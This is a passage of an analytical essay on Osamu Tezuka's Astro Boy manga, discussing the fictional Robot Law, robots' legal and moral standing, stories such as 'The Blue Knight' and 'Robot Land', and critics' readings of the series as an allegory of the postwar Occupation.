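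In the 1964 story "The Greatest Robot on Earth", Atom faces Pluto, a giant that destroys other powerful robots. Anime News Network's *From Astro Boy to Pluto* (2023) stresses that Pluto isn't evil, though the person commanding him is. It also describes a later version in which Pluto learns about friendship and then dies fighting an evil copy of himself that lacks the emotions he has gained. The copy is evil because it has too little heart, which is nearly the opposite of Skunk's theory that evil is an extra piece of heart Atom's makers left out.

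Electro is the strongest evidence against Skunk. The Astro Boy Wiki describes two television versions of the story. In the 1963 series, Skunk abducts the robot and uses him for crimes. In the 2003 series, Skunk steals the robot for secret robberies and at first seems to raise him like a father, but easily abandons him once the police are after him. This later robot appears to have no more of an evil heart than Atom, but he commits robberies because he trusts the wrong man. Good nature alone doesn't keep a robot honest. Atom also has the habit of asking whether he should do what people tell him.

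In the comic, Electro is destroyed and Atom mourns him. Atom would have had little reason to cry if he had seen Electro only as a burglar or a burglar's tool. His grief suggests that he can separate what Electro did from what Electro was, which is a fairly delicate moral judgment.

Tezuka is not consistent about this either. Yamamoto reads *Frankenstein*, in which Atom reforms a villain's robot, as teaching that science is good or evil depending on how people use it. That lesson fits a robot that does whatever its current owner wants, but not Atom, who was created by Tenma and owned by Ham Egg and took after neither of them.

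### The boy and the doll

Atom's feeling and judging can stop in a moment. Natsume recalls a scene from "Crucifix Island" (January to April 1958) in which a villain's gun blows open the hatch in Atom's chest. Atom freezes like a wooden doll. Someone on the villain's side then kicks him, and his face looks pathetic.

As a child, Natsume was hurt by how quickly Atom could go from a living boy to an automaton. He found nothing like it in *Tetsujin 28-gō* (*Gigantor* in English), Mitsuteru Yokoyama's comic about a giant robot that a boy steers by remote control, which was more popular than *Tetsuwan Atom* at the time. The difference makes sense because the boy with the controls is still there when Yokoyama's robot stops, but Atom is himself the boy, so only the reader is left to be upset when he stops.

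A blow can knock out a human too, but an unconscious boy still breathes and looks asleep. Tezuka gave Atom soft plastic skin but drew seams at his joints, and once Atom goes stiff, he looks like little more than a machine. Ochanomizu can usually repair him, so his stillness isn't quite death. In "Resurrection", a 1966 story that Brophy lists, Ochanomizu brings Atom back to life.

The scene in "Crucifix Island" also contradicts *Ambassador Atom*, where Atom goes on arguing without his head. Here he still has his head, but a hole in his chest is enough to leave him as lifeless as a doll.

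## Atom's standing among humans: property, pupil and servant

When the story begins, Atom is property. The law treats him as goods, so Tenma can sell him to a circus. This changes when Ochanomizu wins rights for robots.

Atom's legal standing, meaning what the law lets him do and lets others do to him, changed almost overnight. His social standing, meaning how classmates, neighbours and the police treat him, changed much less. Whether he has moral standing is a separate question. A being has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake, not only because they are useful to somebody else, and no ministry can grant it.

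### The Robot Law

Comics Review, introducing the English volumes, describes the rights that robots have won as "limited". The limits are in the Robot Law, Tezuka's counterpart to the American science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, Tezuka disliked Asimov's laws because they implied that a thinking robot could not be a person. If that is true, it is strange that his own law also limits robots' rights.

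*On the Anticipation of Ethical Conflicts between Humans and Robots* (Krebs, 2006) counts ten laws for robots, following an earlier book by Frederik Schodt, Tezuka's friend and English translator. It mentions three of them, which forbid a robot to harm a human, leave the country without permission, or change its gender. TV Tropes lists all ten, including those three. Robots must also serve humanity and call the person who made them "father". They can make anything except money. They may not take on another robot's face, turn from an adult into a child, damage people's homes or tools, or rebuild a robot that a human has taken apart.

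*The Meaning of Robots* (Okumura, 2014) describes a longer law of thirteen articles, apparently taken from an unofficial Japanese web page. Under Article 1, robots exist to make humans happy. Under Article 11, they are free and may live as equals, but "only insofar as it serves the purpose". A robot that goes abroad and acts without the Ministry's permission can be dismantled or have its energy supply cut indefinitely. The exact wording of the law is therefore uncertain, but both versions begin with service and restrict travel.

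Read strictly, Article 11 gives robots very little freedom. If a robot is free only as far as its freedom makes people happy, anyone annoyed by that freedom has a reason to end it. A robot's service also starts when somebody switches it on and has no end date. Human citizens have duties too, such as paying taxes and, in some countries, military service, and these alone don't make them unfree. But a conscript goes home after a year or two, and nobody tells him that soldiering is his purpose.

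The duty to say "father" is also one-sided. Atom must use the word for Tenma, who sold him, but nothing on the list obliges Tenma to behave like a father. The rule about rebuilding is harsher than it looks, because if a human takes Atom apart, no robot may put him back together, even if the human had no right to dismantle him.

The ban on harm, on the other hand, gives Atom more freedom than Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm by doing nothing. In "Yellow Horse" (October 1955 to February 1956), police inspector Nakamura sends Atom undercover into a gang of drug smugglers. In Comics Review's summary, Atom has to stand by while the gang nearly kills his teacher, Mr. Mustachio, and tortures Ochanomizu and gets him addicted to drugs. Atom can decide to wait, and has to live with that decision, whereas one of Asimov's robots would probably have had to break cover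 at once.

He also breaks the law outright. In a story Krebs read in German as "Die Geistermaschine" ("The Ghost Machine"), Atom secretly leaves the country to save Ochanomizu from a criminal. Krebs concludes that no fixed set of rules can cover every case, and that a robot can be autonomous only if it can override its rules. That seems right, but Atom breaks the travel rule to rescue a human, which is hardly rebellion. A story in which a robot broke the rule for its own benefit would better test how free robots are.

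The rules on identity have a clearer purpose. In "Astro's Been Stolen!", Ochanomizu tells Atom's family that robots need to grow for their mental health and should move into older bodies every ten years. A villain tricks him into putting Atom's electronic brain into an adult body, then steals the boy's body and installs a henchman's mind in it to get into a secret base. A ban on borrowing faces would make sense where that can happen. But nothing on the list stops a child robot from becoming an adult, so Tenma, who complained that Atom did not grow, could legally have moved him into an older body.

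### Home, school and the police

Tezuka recalled in his memoir that readers found it funny that Atom's robot parents were younger than their son. His parents can love him, but they live under the same Robot Law, so they can't do much to help him against a human.

The other children at school often tease and bully Atom for being a robot. Bill Benzon points out in his blog essay *The Robot as Subaltern* (New Savanna, 2010) that Atom has to put up with it because robots cannot harm humans. A rule against hitting makes sense for a pupil with 100,000 horsepower, but it is unfair that nobody seems to enforce one for the rest of the class. He still has real friends there, and he stays on decent terms even with Shibugaki, a rough boy who can be mean to him.

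The police are divided over robots. Inspector Tawashi suspects a robot whenever there is a crime, and he has suspected Atom several times. His subordinate Nakamura is sympathetic to robots. Tawashi is a conscientious detective and has some grounds for his suspicion, since criminals in these stories often use robots. But this should lead him to ask who is giving the orders. If he thinks robots obey the ban on harming people, he should suspect them last.

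Other people exploit the same prejudice. In Benzon's summary of "The Death Balloon", the gangster Skunk, who elsewhere faults Atom for having no evil heart, sends up balloons that look like Atom and explode, killing people. He is working for a mayoral candidate who is campaigning against robots. The scheme makes sense only if many voters are ready to believe that Atom would kill people, despite everything he has done for them.

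### Slaves, a president and a day off

Legal freedom doesn't reach every robot. Benzon describes a small robot who performs all the stunts for a human actor, who takes the credit and keeps him captive in a case. "Robot Land" is set in a theme park much like Disneyland, where every attraction features robots and robot slaves manufacture weapons underground. The owner mistreats the robots above ground as well. Atom, Ochanomizu, Mr. Mustachio and Atom's classmates defeat him and free the robots.

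The park illustrates the Robot Law fairly well. The robots above ground make people happy, as Article 1 requires, and a visitor could not tell whether they were glad to do it. Everyone in the story can see that slavery in a weapons factory is wrong. It is harder to say what would have been wrong with the park if the owner had been kind and had closed the factory, but the robots would still have had no say in what they were for.

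Two other stories go further than rescue. In one, which Krebs knows as "Seine Hoheit Dead Cross" ("His Highness Dead Cross"), a country elects a robot as president, and a group of humans tries to seize power illegally. Benzon, describing what is evidently the same plot, adds that the president is foreign and that his enemies want to destroy him because he is a robot. Atom has to protect him. Brophy calls Tezuka's robots and cyborgs "disenfranchised post-humans", but "disenfranchised" doesn't quite fit a robot who can win an election. Still, it is not obvious how a robot president could give orders to humans under a law like Japan's, unless perhaps governing counted as serving them.

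In the short story "Mad Machine", a robot official asks for one day a year without work, to be called Machine Day. Humans resist and threaten to plunge the country into chaos. The demand is smaller than the presidency, but it goes more directly against the Robot Law because it would give every robot a day to use as it chose, while a robot president could hold office with all the other robots still serving.

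Benzon's account fits the series as a whole better than Krebs's. He notes that Atom, Ochanomizu and Mr. Mustachio keep insisting both that robots are the equals of humans and that they exist to serve them. On this view, robots serve by nature, while anything humans owe robots has to come from a special law. Krebs takes the two stories, both of which the robots win, as proof that Tezuka was strictly in favour of equal rights. He says that humans end up recognising robots as equals each time. But whichever story came second had to start again from inequality, unless the earlier recognition applied in only one country.

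### Whether Atom counts for his own sake

Ochanomizu clearly cares about Atom, but he also depends on him. In "Cobalt" (June to September 1954), Atom goes missing on a mission during an atomic crisis, and Ochanomizu hurriedly builds a duplicate, Cobalt, to replace him, much as Tenma had built Atom to replace a boy. He then realises that Cobalt only has to find Atom. The approaching deadline makes his decision to build a replacement understandable, but he is treating Atom like equipment. He looks for Atom because he needs him, so the story doesn't show whether he would have looked otherwise.

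A better argument for Atom's moral standing comes from a story in which humans were manufactured. In "The 100 Million Year Old Crime" (March to April 1967), an ancient alien confesses to having created humanity by meddling with the genes of Earth's creatures. He blames himself for everything humans have done since and plans to wipe them out. Atom argues with him and secures a bargain that the alien doesn't intend to keep.

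If making a being gave its maker the right to dispose of it, the alien would be within his rights. Humans who reject that conclusion can't use the same principle to defend Tenma. They could reply that humans are alive and Atom isn't, a distinction Tezuka himself sometimes made. *About Tezuka Osamu* quotes him as saying that humans and other life forms are "completely equal as living beings", which leaves out machines. But being alive can't be the whole reason a person's interests matter, since grass is alive too. Those interests seem to matter because people can suffer and want things, and the stories show Atom doing both.

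The detective Homespun makes the line between humans and robots harder to draw. In a story that Krebs read as "Die künstliche Sonne" ("The Artificial Sun"), Homespun needs one operation after another and gradually turns into a robot, which he protests at first and later accepts. Krebs concludes that for Tezuka, a human who becomes a machine does not change in kind. The operations alone don't prove this, because a gradual change can still end in a real difference. But Homespun would have minded pain or a prison cell just as much after the last operation as before the first. Under the Robot Law, he would at some point have started to need permission to go abroad, and it is hard to imagine which operation would have triggered that requirement.

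In one of the English volumes, Tezuka (2002), Atom is stuck in the twentieth century, where he loses his rights and has to begin the fight for robots' rights himself. He is the same robot as before, so his interests can't have depended on the law. In the same volume he saves the Earth from a voracious Martian fungus, and then saves the fungus, which is intelligent, from a hydrogen bomb, even though it is neither human nor harmless.

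### "The Blue Knight"

Most of the robots Atom helps want better treatment from humans, but the Blue Knight, who leads a robot revolt in the 1965 story named after him, wants to leave humans altogether. According to TV Tropes' *Characters*, he means to found a nation where robots can live freely, whatever the consequences. The robots have grievances that drive the revolt, and one in the story mourns his murdered wife and son.

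Tanaka summarises the ending in *War and Peace in the Art of Tezuka Osamu*. The Blue Knight attacks Dr. Rosso, who created the rebels, and Atom is wrecked, apparently beyond repair, while trying to protect him. The series ran for two more years, although Tanaka takes this ending, in March 1966, for the end of the whole series. *Astro Boy Volume 19*, The Slings and Arrows' review of the English edition, treats the story and its 1966 sequel, "Astro Boy Reborn", as one long chain of events.

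Atom could hardly object to a separate nation in itself, since he proposed something similar in *Ambassador Atom* when he divided two peoples between two planets. But he offered that plan to stop a massacre, and it required consent and an equal sacrifice from both sides, while the Blue Knight is willing to kill for his separate nation.

TV Tropes compares the Blue Knight to Malcolm X and Atom to Martin Luther King. The comparison with King gives Atom too much credit. King organised mass campaigns against unjust laws and went to jail for it, while Atom works with the police and, when he breaks the law, usually does so to rescue somebody.

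In Tanaka's view, Atom struggles because he thinks of himself as both a robot and a human. When robots rebel, he often can't decide whose side to take, yet he always ends up serving human happiness, frequently sacrificing his own body. If he weighed each revolt freely, one would expect him to join one occasionally, so he may not be free to choose. Protecting Rosso doesn't settle the matter, because a decent human might also have stepped between a man and his killer. In "Robot Land," Atom does side with robots against a human. He will fight a cruel owner but not humans as a group, and the stories don't make clear whether he chose this limit or was built with it.

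### The beating and the Occupation

In 1967 Tezuka wrote in the newspaper *Tokyo Shimbun* that his subject was the deep misunderstandings that might arise between humans and robots, and that he had never meant to write about "a glorious scientific civilization". *The Astro Boy Essays* (Schodt, 2007) traces this theme to a humiliation at the end of the war, when American soldiers beat Tezuka because he could not make himself understood in English.

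In Tanaka's version, a single soldier hit Tezuka for trying to stop him from tearing up a picture that Tezuka had drawn to sell to the troops. Both accounts could describe the same quarrel, in a language Tezuka barely spoke, or there may have been two quarrels. Tezuka was unreliable about the origins of his own work, as his mistake about the hydrogen bomb test shows. The beating is easy to believe, but it is less certain that the series came from it. The massacre in *Ambassador Atom* grows out of hunger and jealousy, and everyone involved shares a language. Atom's schooldays fit the memory better, because Atom, like Tezuka, can't hit back.

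Building on the passage from Schodt, Benzon reads the robots as "subalterns", a subordinate people who stand for the occupied Japanese, and the humans as the occupying forces. Atom is the most powerful being around, yet he cheerfully takes orders, and Benzon thinks this let Tezuka express mixed feelings about an Occupation that he resented but may also have considered necessary. The robots' rights also fit this reading, since they come from a ministry run by humans, just as Occupation officials drafted Japan's postwar constitution.

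The dates only partly fit this reading. The Occupation ended in April 1952, the month *Tetsuwan Atom* began, so that whole series appeared in a country that was governing itself again. Resentment can easily outlast an occupation, but this one had been over for thirteen years by the time of "The Blue Knight". The robots are also more innocent than the people they are supposed to represent, since humans made them to serve, whereas Japan had fought and lost a war. One reader of Benzon's essay asked how well the robots could stand for a country that had recently ruled imperial subjects of its own. Benzon sees the danger of evasion, but suggests that leaving real nations out of the story may have freed Tezuka from old recriminations.

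Publishing conventions offer a more mundane explanation. Yamamoto (2024), in *Representations of Nuclear Energy*, says that the artists and editors of 1950s boys' comics filtered out real social problems that adults thought unsuitable for children. No survivors of Hiroshima or Nagasaki appear in *Tetsuwan Atom*. A story about American soldiers beating up a Japanese artist would have had little chance of being published in *Shōnen*, whatever Tezuka wanted to say.

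The better-known Atom is a cheerful child of science. Krebs finds Tezuka's future optimistic, even euphoric, about technology, and sees its real conflicts as being between the people who develop robots and the people who use them, rather than between humans and robots. The robot president's enemies are hard to fit into that account. Yamamoto notes that Atom's light-hearted image spread only with the television series, and that the 1950s comics include many dark and tragic stories. The series was four years old by 1967, so Tezuka may have been protesting against his own success.

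The cheerful image has still lasted. Okumura had heard people in robotics cite Atom's schooling as evidence that the Japanese live easily with robots, and answered that Atom's Robot Law is harsher than Asimov's. Gray (2026) describes Japanese robotics communities that still explain their openness to artificial beings partly through memories of friendly robot characters. Gray regards this as a way of justifying their work, not as proof of a single Japanese outlook. Such memories aren't false, since the technology in *Tetsuwan Atom* is marvellous, but they leave out how people treat the robots.

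Benzon also suggests that adults may have read the series as a parable about Japan from the beginning. His evidence is a 1964 advertisement, reported by Schodt, in which a novelist, a professor and a sumo wrestler all said they loved it. But Yamamoto says that in the 1950s readers gave up comics before leaving primary school and adults were ashamed to be seen with them, and that this began to change only in the 1960s. Benzon's other suggestion, that children saw in the series their own position in a world run by adults, is more plausible for the first readers, since a ten-year-old boy in 1952, like Atom, needed permission to travel and had to obey a man he called father.
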